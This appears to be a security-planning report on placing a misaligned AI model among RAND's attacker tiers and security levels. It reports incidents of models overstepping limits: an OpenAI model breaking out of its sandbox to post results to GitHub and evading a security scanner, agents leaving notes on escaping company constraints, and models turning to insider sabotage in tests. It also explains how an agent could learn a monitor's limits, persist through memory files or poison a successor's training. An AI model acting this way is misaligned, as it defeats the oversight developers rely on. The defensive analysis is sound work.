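# Where a misaligned AI model belongs among the attacker tiers used in security planning

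## Attacker tiers, security levels and the misaligned insider

Organisations that guard valuable computer systems plan against particular classes of attacker. A firm worried about a foreign intelligence service buys different protections and spends far more than one worried about amateur hackers. AI developers plan in the same way against people who might steal their models. They also have to consider attacks from the inside by a model they build and run themselves.

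A developer might run several thousand copies of one model on its own computers. The copies write and edit the developer's code, including code that will train the next model, and they hold whatever credentials that work needs. The developer cannot rule out that the model has acquired aims nobody intended, and it wants protections that would hold if it has. Should it prepare as it would for a disgruntled employee, a criminal gang or a state? Parts of this scenario already exist. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

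### Why planners rank attackers

An attacker tier is a class of attackers with stated resources, such as ten skilled people with a few months and a million dollars. Assuming a specific tier, rather than attack in general, lets a security team work out which ways into its systems such a group could use. The team can then list the protections needed to block them and estimate what those protections would cost.

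The main scale for AI developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND (2024). Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run it. One reason RAND wanted fixed tiers is that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements, so two careful firms can reach very different conclusions about what good security takes. RAND considers this reasonable when a firm risks only its own money, but a problem when a breach would hurt everyone else. Fixed tiers were also needed for AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which often define their levels by the attackers a model must withstand but in 2024 did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

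RAND also concedes that a predefined list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs. This danger is greater when the attacker is a kind the list's makers did not anticipate.

Ranking attackers does not settle which tier a developer should plan for. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It presents the scale as a guide to what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to secure a given asset against an attacker of a given capability. Placing a misaligned model on the scale specifies the attacker's capability.

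### Insiders, privileged access and misaligned models

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The examples in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* include employees, contractors, repair staff, people who develop the organisation's products and people who know its weaknesses. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or understanding to do harm. The harm can be unintentional, and the *insider threat* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers insiders who act "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA's list of harms includes sabotage, which covers damage to research, code or infrastructure even when nothing is stolen.

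Permission to see information does not include permission to use it in any way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw this distinction when they define their subject. Under their definition, an employee who is allowed to read a trade secret acts without authorisation by passing it to an outsider. A defence that only checks credentials will miss this attacker, because every login was legitimate.

Insiders can have ordinary or privileged access. NIST's *privilege* entry describes a privilege as a right to access an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. Its *privileged user* entry describes a user whom the organisation authorises, and therefore trusts, to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not perform. By that definition, a model has privileged access if it may edit the code that logs its own actions or grants permissions, and ordinary access if it may edit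 only the code of a product feature.

Some of these terms fit software better than others. NIST grants privileges to an "entity", and one of the definitions of a user that it lists covers an entity "human or machine". CISA defines an insider as a person. It revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, and the new material on AI deals with people who use AI to manipulate or deceive staff. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several practitioners who want the guidance to go further. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, counts AI agents inside a company among its insiders, and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warns of agents whose broad, persistent permissions let them act beyond their intended scope. Both firms sell products for managing such permissions, so they have a commercial reason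 to favor a wider definition. The wider definition is still sensible, because insiders are dangerous due to their access, and an agent can have access just as an employee can.

A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, including by acting against the developer. The term excludes cases such as a model that sends a confidential file to the wrong address by mistake, which resembles CISA's accidental insider, and a model that an outside hacker has hijacked, which is the hacker's tool. The misaligned model belongs with CISA's intentional insiders, although the motives CISA gives for them, personal gain and grievance, may not apply to a model.

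Laboratory evidence shows that such behaviour is possible. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers then threatened to replace the models with a newer version, or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with their goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to malicious insider behaviour when nothing else would avert the replacement or achieve the goal. The companies were fictional and the researchers had closed off the other ways out, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in real deployments, but it does justify planning for it. In what follows, an AI insider is a misaligned model that acts through access its developer or deployer has given it.

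### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table sets out the resources in each definition.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Skill | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | None | None |
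| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced information security professionals | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outside groups; significant for insiders, who have far fewer resources and less expertise |
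| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience across professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | Vast, with state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, but years ahead of the public state of the art | State-level, with the same state resources | Access developed over decades |

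The figures are upper limits, since each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" one with the stated resources. A gang of four professionals with $200,000 and a few months therefore falls in OC3. From OC2 upwards, the headcount grows tenfold at each step, while the budget grows by a factor of ten or a hundred. The titles are only examples of who might fall into a category, and RAND follows the definition where the two conflict.

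The scale ranks operations rather than attackers, so one attacker can appear at several points on it. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, by RAND's estimate, and they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An AI developer therefore needs to know both whether a state might attack it and how badly that state wants what it has.

RAND defines each attacker category to include the capacities of all the categories below it. Attackers differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and prior access, but RAND combines these into a single order to allow rough comparison. It places human insiders in OC3. For attackers who match no definition neatly, RAND advises choosing the closest category and then adjusting the protections wherever the real threat differs from it. An AI insider calls for this approach, and the adjustments may matter more than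 the category.

### From a tier to a list of protections

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five categories. RAND defines a level by its outcome:

- **SL1:** a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- **SL3:** a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
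- **SL4:** a system that can likely thwart most OC4 operations, the standard work of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, the few to which the most capable states give top priority.

SL5 is worded more weakly than the other levels. In 2024 RAND considered it out of reach and expected developers to need help from the national security community to achieve it. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

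To decide which measures belong in which level, RAND first listed the ways an attacker could get at the weights. It found 38 of these attack vectors, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a software vulnerability unknown to the vendor, so that no patch exists |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up a password |
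| Undermining the access control system | 4 | An intentional backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | A prompt that causes the system around a model to execute code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
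| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the organisation builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use. It also listed a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

Each attack vector then received a score from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five attacker categories. The score roughly estimates how likely it is that a single operation of that capacity could carry out the attack. This requires that the target has the weakness, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to do so given the cost and risk. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps must follow. Where a category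 contains very different attackers, the score reflects the one best able to perform the attack.

Under RAND's basic rule, a measure against a vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For example, if a hypothetical vector scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, measures against it would start at SL3, because OC3 is the first category for which the attack is feasible. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer needs to address them if it plans for states, but not if it plans only for criminals. Rather than applying the rule mechanically, RAND adjusted the levels in repeated rounds with its experts, partly to ensure that a second layer of protection would remain if the first failed.

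A developer that places a misaligned model in OC4 rather than OC3 takes on a longer and much more expensive list of security measures. Some of the added measures would guard against things that a model may be unable to do.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores are based on the judgement of 32 experts whom RAND interviewed: 6 government specialists in information security, 6 from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (8 of them in security), 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. The experts gave first estimates, commented on the resulting drafts, and met in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages. Where an expert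 called an attack infeasible for a category of attacker that had demonstrably carried it out, RAND relied on the record of past attacks instead.

The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less on OC4 and OC5. They differed widely over attacks through leaked signals and over direct access to zero-days in bulk. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects that its scores for states are too low, because the best operations stay hidden for years or are never discovered.

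Some of this disagreement is harmless because the placing rule depends only on whether a score exceeds 1. A measure's level is the same whether the experts settle on 3 or on 5. Disagreement matters at the boundary between 1 and 2, and for the eight vectors that only states can use, that boundary falls in the part of the scale where the experts agreed least. The line between SL4 and SL5 is therefore less definite than a numbered list suggests.

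Two assumptions behind the scores matter for an AI insider. First, the scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only basic protections, roughly SL1, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to defeat. A high score therefore does not predict success against a well-defended developer. Second, each score describes one operation. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Attempts by copies of a single model are unlikely to be independent, since the copies share the same abilities and blind spots, but a developer that runs thousands of them still cannot judge its risk from the odds of a single attempt.

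The largest limit is scope. RAND's 2024 report covers the theft, copying or mimicry of model weights. It sets aside the integrity and availability of AI systems and leaves out vectors such as training data poisoning because they are seldom part of a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts to identify 44 vectors for stealing know-how, but they kept the five attacker categories and also focused on confidentiality. They do warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might show restricted information to the wrong employee, and that poisoned training data might make a model leak secrets when triggered. In these cases the model either leaks information by accident or carries out someone else's plan.

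A developer with several thousand copies of a model working in its code faces risks beyond theft of the weights. A misaligned model could quietly weaken the next model's training code or switch off a monitor without moving any weights. RAND's scores do not estimate how feasible such sabotage is for any category of attacker.

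## Why a single scale has trouble with insiders

A single scale suits attackers whose resources grow together. A better-funded group of hackers usually also has more people, more skill and better tools. Insiders break this pattern because an employee might be able to open the company's most sensitive systems and still know less about hacking than a hobbyist. RAND had to put such a person somewhere on its scale and chose the middle.

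### What the two simplifications do

RAND combines several resources into one scale and has each tier include those below it. This forces a ranking on attackers who have no natural order. For example, a crime syndicate might have ten professionals, a million dollars and no access to the target, while a lone employee has a valid login and a few thousand dollars. The syndicate has more of almost everything except access, so which of them is more capable depends on the attack.

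The cumulative rule causes a different problem because it works for money but not for access. Anyone with $10 million also has $10,000, but a foreign intelligence agency with nobody inside a company can't necessarily edit the company's private code as its own engineers can. A cumulative scale assumes the agency is at least as able to do so. That assumption is easier to defend if the agency has a year to gain access. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, so a state with a hundred people assigned to the operation has several ways to turn money and time into access. However, it doesn't start with that access and could be caught trying to get it.

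The order of the tiers also suggests an order in which to prepare, but a company may face insider threats earlier than that order implies. A start-up has employees from its first week, probably long before a crime syndicate takes an interest in it. Yet insiders first appear in OC3, so the protections for SL1 and SL2 do not have to stop them. RAND points this out, calling insider threats one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and remain exposed to its own staff.

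### Why employees share a tier with crime syndicates

RAND acknowledges that OC3 is more diverse than the other categories. OC3 groups disgruntled employees with outside criminal organisations because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures overlap only in part. This grouping is based on how much the defender has to spend, unlike the rest of the scale, which is based on the attacker's resources.

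SL3 deals with this diversity by including every measure needed against either kind of attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping syndicates takes ten measures, stopping insiders takes nine, and six of these are the same. SL3 would then include thirteen measures. A company worried only about insiders would adopt four it did not need, and one worried only about syndicates would adopt three.

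A single scale is a reasonable compromise because defenses against insiders and outsiders overlap considerably. RAND tells planners at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, whether because they work for the company, hold a zero-day or have studied the system for longer than its developers. A second, independent layer of security helps in all three cases. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as employees or take over an employee's device. Other measures help more against one group than the other. For example, very frequent software updates close holes that an outsider might need, but an employee with a valid login often doesn't need one.

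The grouping makes the feasibility scores harder for a planner to use. Because each score reflects the category's best attacker, an OC3 score might describe an employee in one row and a syndicate in the next. Together, the scores describe an attacker with the skills of ten professionals and the access of a senior researcher. Such an attacker could exist, for example if a syndicate bribed the researcher. But the scores overstate the threat from an employee acting alone for every attack that requires money or a team.

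Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this grouping in 2026, but their security levels separate insiders by who backs them. Their third level, which corresponds to OC3, introduces an insider threat programme with background screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The fourth level addresses operatives whom a state has planted among the staff. Because these operatives remain difficult to detect, encryption between research compartments is supposed to limit what any one of them can reach. A planted operative and a disgruntled employee might have identical permissions and differ only in their backing.

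The experts in that study also judged that even OC1 attackers, who by definition start with no access to the organisation, could feasibly exploit risks from former employees. Former employees may have lost their logins, but they still know how the organisation works. RAND does not list knowledge of the target among the resources for its tiers, although CISA treats it as enough to make someone an insider.

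### Lower and upper bounds

The difficulty can be stated exactly. The notation and the two terms below are this report's own and do not come from RAND.

Describe an attacker as a list of resources, and write a(i) for the amount of resource i that the attacker has. Some resources come in numbers, such as dollars or people. Others, such as skill or access, come only in ranks from less to more. Describe each tier k as a list of thresholds, and write t(k, i) for the amount of resource i that tier k includes. Because the tiers are cumulative, t(k, i) never falls as k rises. Two tiers then describe the attacker:

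- The **lower-bound tier** is the highest k for which a(i) ≥ t(k, i) for every resource i. The attacker has everything on that tier's list.
- The **upper-bound tier** is the lowest k for which a(i) ≤ t(k, i) for every resource i. That tier matches or exceeds the attacker on everything.

A developer can use these bounds to choose a security level if extra resources never make an attack harder. The attacker can do anything that an operation at the lower-bound tier can do, so the developer needs at least the security level matched to that tier. The level matched to the upper-bound tier should be enough, because an operation at that tier can do anything the attacker can do. This second conclusion holds only if the list covers every resource that matters, since an attacker with a valuable unlisted resource could exceed the upper bound.

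If both bounds equal k, the attacker has exactly t(k, i) of every resource i and so matches one tier on the whole list. An attacker whose resources rise together but fall between two tiers gets neighbouring bounds. For example, a gang of four professionals with a few months, $200,000 and better infrastructure than a lone hacker has a lower bound of OC2 and an upper bound of OC3, and rounding up to OC3 introduces little error. If the bounds are two or more tiers apart, the attacker's resources do not rise together, and any single tier will be a bad estimate of at least one of them.

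### A researcher with access and little money

One example is a senior researcher who has turned against her employer. She works alone, has several months, can spend $5,000, knows a little about information security, and owns no attack infrastructure. Her job gives her access to sensitive systems. The table compares her with the tiers, counting insider access as part of OC3.

| Resource | The researcher | Highest tier whose threshold she meets | Lowest tier that covers her |
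|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | OC2 | OC1 |
| Time | Several months | OC3 | OC3 |
| Budget | $5,000 | OC1 | OC2 |
| Skill | Limited | OC1 | OC1 |
| Infrastructure | None | OC1 | OC1 |
| Prior access | Significant | OC4 | OC3 |

Her lower-bound tier is the lowest entry in the third column, OC1. Her upper-bound tier is the highest entry in the last column, OC3. (The entries for people look reversed because OC1 and OC2 both list one person. OC4 appears for access because it inherits what OC3 includes.)

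RAND's choice of OC3 therefore matches the researcher's upper bound. The choice is cautious, but it also depends on how one reads the definition. If OC3 covered only outside groups, it would include no prior access. The next tier whose definition lists prior access is OC5, where that access is developed over decades, so her range would run from OC1 to OC5. By including insiders in OC3, RAND avoids placing a lone employee in the same tier as the largest state operations.

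If the researcher had $1 million, neither bound would change, because her limited skill keeps the lower bound at OC1 and her access and time already put the upper bound at OC3. If a state agency instead recruited her and backed her with a hundred specialists, $10 million, a year and its own infrastructure, both bounds would be OC4. A single scale describes her quite well in that case, because she matches an OC4 operation in every respect, but it has trouble with an employee acting alone.

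Her two bounds also leave out the resources between her scarcest and most plentiful. They don't show how one resource can replace another, as when her login lets her in without the skill to break in. A planner has to look at particular attacks to find out which bound describes her better. OC3 fits better when she copies a document she is allowed to read, since her access is nearly all she needs, but she is closer to an amateur when the attack requires buying a zero-day or bribing a guard. The wider the gap between the bounds, the more a planner will have to adjust the protections that come with the chosen tier.

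### Where other schemes put insiders

Security planners ranked insiders long before model weights were a concern, and they have not agreed on where insiders belong. In 1991, Abraham and colleagues at IBM divided attackers into three classes and put knowledgeable insiders in the middle, above clever outsiders and below funded organisations. Their ranking gives weight to knowledge of the system, which RAND's list leaves out. But a single ranking still can't show that a clever outsider may have technical skills the insider lacks, or that a funded organisation with no inside contact may know less about the system than the people who maintain it.

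A five-level scheme from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, puts insiders lower. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, lists "domestic insiders" at level 2, alongside activists, spammers and industrial spies. The scheme rates attackers on capability, intent (what they want, and how badly) and targeting (how narrowly and persistently they pursue one organisation). Level 2 capability means limited resources, expertise and opportunities. Many disgruntled employees have limited resources and expertise, but a database administrator who works inside the target every day has many opportunities to attack it.

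The same paper comes close to the idea of two bounds. Its example is an extremist group that rates 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. An organisation might take the maximum and prepare for level 5, or take the minimum and prepare for level 3. Bodeau and colleagues leave this choice to each organisation's attitude to risk, but they assume that each organisation will apply the same weighting to every attacker it considers relevant. This matters for insiders because a firm that took the maximum for foreign states and the minimum for its own staff would end up with levels that were not comparable.

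Rating intent separately also captures an attacker's concern about detection, which a scale of resources misses. The level 2 attacker in this scheme acts without that concern. An employee who wants to keep her job while she damages a project will be very concerned about detection, and Bodeau and colleagues associate that kind of caution with level 4. She might therefore rate 2 for capability and 4 for intent. But separate ratings don't solve the main problem, because the capability rating still combines resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. An insider's strengths and weaknesses are both included in that rating, so they can still cancel out.

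NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* similarly uses separate ratings for capability, intent and targeting. Each organisation defines its own method, including the values each factor can take and how they combine. NIST recommends stating these choices and the reasons for each rating, so that different experts can reach the same result from the same data. A firm could therefore give access its own rating, but two firms could also rate the same employee very differently. That problem led RAND to prefer fixed levels.

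Frameworks at the other end have a narrower scope and more concrete requirements. RAND's example is the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, which cover industrial control systems and have their own security levels. Such frameworks can be specific because the systems they cover have much in common. Similarly, a fixed list of protections works best when the attackers assigned to a level resemble each other, and the attackers in OC3 do not.

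*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a Defense Science Board study for the US Department of Defense, ranks attackers in six tiers by skill and resources but has no separate tier for insiders. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI spend billions of dollars and several years creating vulnerabilities in systems that are otherwise well protected. States at Tier VI can also use spies who rely on bribery and blackmail. None of the six definitions describes an employee acting alone.

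Insiders fit oddly into these tiers. A lone software developer belongs near the bottom by budget. But a developer who slips a weakness into the employer's product has created a vulnerability, and creating vulnerabilities is what distinguishes Tier V from the tiers below. A state might spend years influencing a product's design or manufacture to do this, while the developer can do it in an ordinary working day.

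Putting the developer in Tier V because of the damage would also lead a planner to the wrong response, a strategy designed for governments. The Defense Science Board concluded that the military could not fully defend its systems against Tiers V and VI and had to rely partly on deterrence. It expected deterrence to work because only a few states posed such threats, these states had much to lose, and the United States was confident it could identify who was behind an attack of that size. It did not expect to deter lone wolves.

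### The same attack from outside and inside

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, offer a way to score the attack itself. Evaluators add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity to reach it, and equipment that the attack requires. A higher total means a more demanding attack. Insiders get two of these five factors, knowledge and opportunity, from their jobs.

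The table scores the same attack, secretly altering a script in a company's private code, once for an outsider and once for the engineer who maintains the script. Each factor is scored from 0 (easy) to 3 (very demanding). The scores are illustrative, not the standard's own values.

| Factor | Outsider | Engineer who maintains the script |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (months to find a way in) | 0 (an afternoon) |
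| Expertise | 2 (experienced intruder) | 1 (ordinary programming) |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 (must discover how unpublished systems fit together) | 0 (learned on the job) |
| Opportunity | 3 (must gain access and keep it unnoticed) | 0 (valid login) |
| Equipment | 1 (rented servers) | 0 (work laptop) |
| **Total** | **12** | **1** |

The outsider and the engineer make the same change to the script and cause the same damage. Eleven of the outsider's twelve points come from reaching a position the engineer already holds. The engineer's low score means that even a weak attacker could succeed from her position, so it doesn't show that she is weak.

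Stronger passwords and faster software updates would raise the outsider's total and leave the engineer's at 1. If the company required a colleague to approve every change, the engineer would have to deceive or recruit that colleague, and her scores for opportunity and expertise would go up. An outsider using a stolen login would meet the same obstacle. This is one reason measures against insiders often help against intruders too, and why the reverse is less often true.

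The engineer's advantage doesn't apply to every attack. Suppose she wants to remove a drive from a locked data centre that she isn't allowed to enter. She may know which building to look for, which saves her a point or two, but she faces the same guards and doors as any stranger. A simple total can also mislead here, because four easy factors don't help someone who cannot reach the drive. She would need separate scores for the script and the drive, and a list of what she can access would predict both better than her job title.

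## What access and system knowledge a deployed model has

An AI insider's access depends mostly on the job its developer gives it. The same model can answer a stranger's cooking question in one session and edit its successor's training code in another. Placing it among the attacker tiers therefore requires knowing how developers use models internally, and most of the evidence on this comes from the developers themselves.

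### How much of the work models handle

Anthropic claims the largest share, saying in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. It sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high figure also helps advertise its product.

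Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI has said the share of its computing power used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose own coding model serves more than 100,000 of its developers.

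Anthropic's figures on how independently Claude works are better evidence of its access than the share of code it writes, since a person might paste in all of that code by hand. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

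These figures are self-reported too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff and models carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated they were. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The figures are enough to show that models do a large part of the work inside some developers, but not to compare developers.

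### Access in four roles

The table pairs four common roles with the attack vectors each makes unnecessary. The vectors come from RAND, which did not match them to AI roles. The pairings are a judgement about typical set-ups, and a particular developer may grant more or less access.

| Role | What the model can reach | Vectors it no longer needs | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | The user's messages and files, and any tools the service offers | Almost none | A way into the developer's systems |
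| Coding agent with a user's credentials | Whatever that user may read, edit or run | Social engineering, password cracking and exposed credentials, as ways to get a first login | More permissions, wherever the user's own rights stop |
| Agent in training and research infrastructure | Training code, data and experiments, and perhaps stored weights | The same, plus tampering with outside code that the developer builds into its own | For theft, a way to move data out; for sabotage of code it may edit, perhaps nothing |
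| Reviewer of other agents' work | Proposed changes and records from many agents | A backdoor or flaw in the approval system, where its verdict is final | Someone or something to propose a harmful change |

A chat model runs on servers that hold its weights, but that doesn't give it access to them. The surrounding software loads the weights and passes the model's text to the user, and ordinarily that text can't open files. RAND's list of attack vectors includes an exception, a prompt that causes the surrounding system to execute code. Unless the system has such a flaw, a chat model starts with roughly the same access as a customer.

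A coding agent starts with much more access. It already has permission to run code, so it needs a software vulnerability only to exceed the user's permissions. Those permissions also tend to be broader than the task requires, so an agent that a developer asks to fix one test might be able to read a dozen unrelated projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the know-how behind AI systems is spread across code, documents and messages, unlike model weights, which a company can keep in a few guarded places. An ordinary coding agent might therefore read valuable research secrets every day but have no way to reach the weights.

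An agent in the training infrastructure may have access to both, and its permission to edit matters as much as its permission to read. Its normal work could include changing how a training run filters its data, whereas a thief in the same position would still have to exfiltrate the weights.

A misaligned model that reviews code or transcripts could do serious harm by approving something it should have stopped, even if it has no right to edit anything. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, so the company has a reason to hand more of it to models. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

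### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a general-purpose model misused its access inside the company. The model can work alone for very long periods, and staff were using it on a limited, monitored basis.

During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the workplace messaging service Slack. The public benchmark it was working on instead said to post them to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its test environment blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness and then published the results. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way around it.

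In both cases the model used the access it had to get access it lacked. Human insiders typically do the same, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a comparison of human and AI insiders by a personnel-security specialist and an AI researcher. But the model told the user that it was getting around the scanner, which a spy would not have done. It also seems to have been pursuing its task too stubbornly and against instructions, rather than working against OpenAI. The case is good evidence that a model may not stay within its permissions, but weak evidence of hidden hostility.

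OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases shows how much access a user's credentials can give a model. The model found that a resource had disappeared and connected to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried to connect to colleagues' machines, but failed.

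OpenAI has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after. All of this is the company's own account, which Transformer estimates came at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident.

### What carries over between sessions

Security planners often describe insiders' access as persistent. For an employee, this means that her login keeps working and that she remembers what she did the day before. A model's permissions last as long as the developer keeps starting sessions with them, but by default each new session begins with no record of the previous one.

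Sessions can be long, and OpenAI expects some models to act on their own for days or even weeks. But much of an open session may be idle. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Sabotage that took three months would probably have to survive many restarts, and it could do so in several ways.

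The simplest way for an agent to carry knowledge between sessions is a memory file, in which it writes notes for a later session to load. Such files are useful for honest work, and they also let the developer read, correct or delete the notes, which an employer can't do with a human insider's memory.

Shared repositories are harder to check because they contain so much other material. A script with a deliberate flaw keeps working even if no model remembers writing it. Text in a repository or a common message board can also carry a plan from one agent to another. Developers set up such channels on purpose. In an Anthropic research project that The Next Web described, nine agents working in parallel shared their findings through a forum. Transformer, however, cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves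 from the company's constraints. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had passed notes to one another for months beforehand.

Copies of the same model need less written down because they have the same weights, so an aim that training instilled is present in each of them from the start. They would still need to find out which file an earlier copy had altered and how it had explained the change. If the aim instead arose from something in one session's conversation, other copies wouldn't share it, and the copy that had it would need to persuade them through a note.

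A successor model has new weights, so a misaligned model could pass an aim to it only through its training. Anthropic says that Claude increasingly generates and processes training data, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A misaligned model doing this work could try to poison the training of future systems, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by astrangeattractor, raises as a hypothetical risk. This would be the most durable route and probably the most difficult, because the model would have to predict how a small change in the data would affect a much larger training run.

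An AI insider's access is persistent in a weaker sense than an employee's because, although its permissions persist, its plans depend on files and data that the developer owns and could inspect. The protection this gives depends on how often someone inspects those files and data.

### What a model knows about the systems around it

A model's knowledge of its developer's systems comes partly from training. Any recent model has learned a great deal about programming and computer security from public text, and some developers also train their models on private material. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Pandey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own software engineering data. Every copy of a model has the knowledge it gained this way. Removing a model's permission to read a file does not remove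 what it learned from that file in training, although that knowledge goes out of date as the code changes.

The model learns the rest by reading while it works. An agent fixing a program can search the current code, its documentation and perhaps engineers' messages about it. This information is up to date and detailed, but it covers only what the agent has permission to read, and the agent loses it when the session ends unless something records it.

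The monitoring may remain hidden from the agent. An agent has to understand the code to do its job, but it rarely needs to understand the system that watches it, so a developer can keep the monitor's code and records elsewhere with little disruption to its work. The agent also learns from the error messages that faulty code produces, but it sees nothing when a monitor saves a transcript for later.

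An online monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000, according to Mint. A separate system examines the records afterwards. An agent can notice a block, so it might work out the online monitor's limits by trial and error, but it has no similar way to learn that the later review flagged its transcript. OpenAI also concluded from its long-running model that such a model can learn what an approval system misses and work around it.

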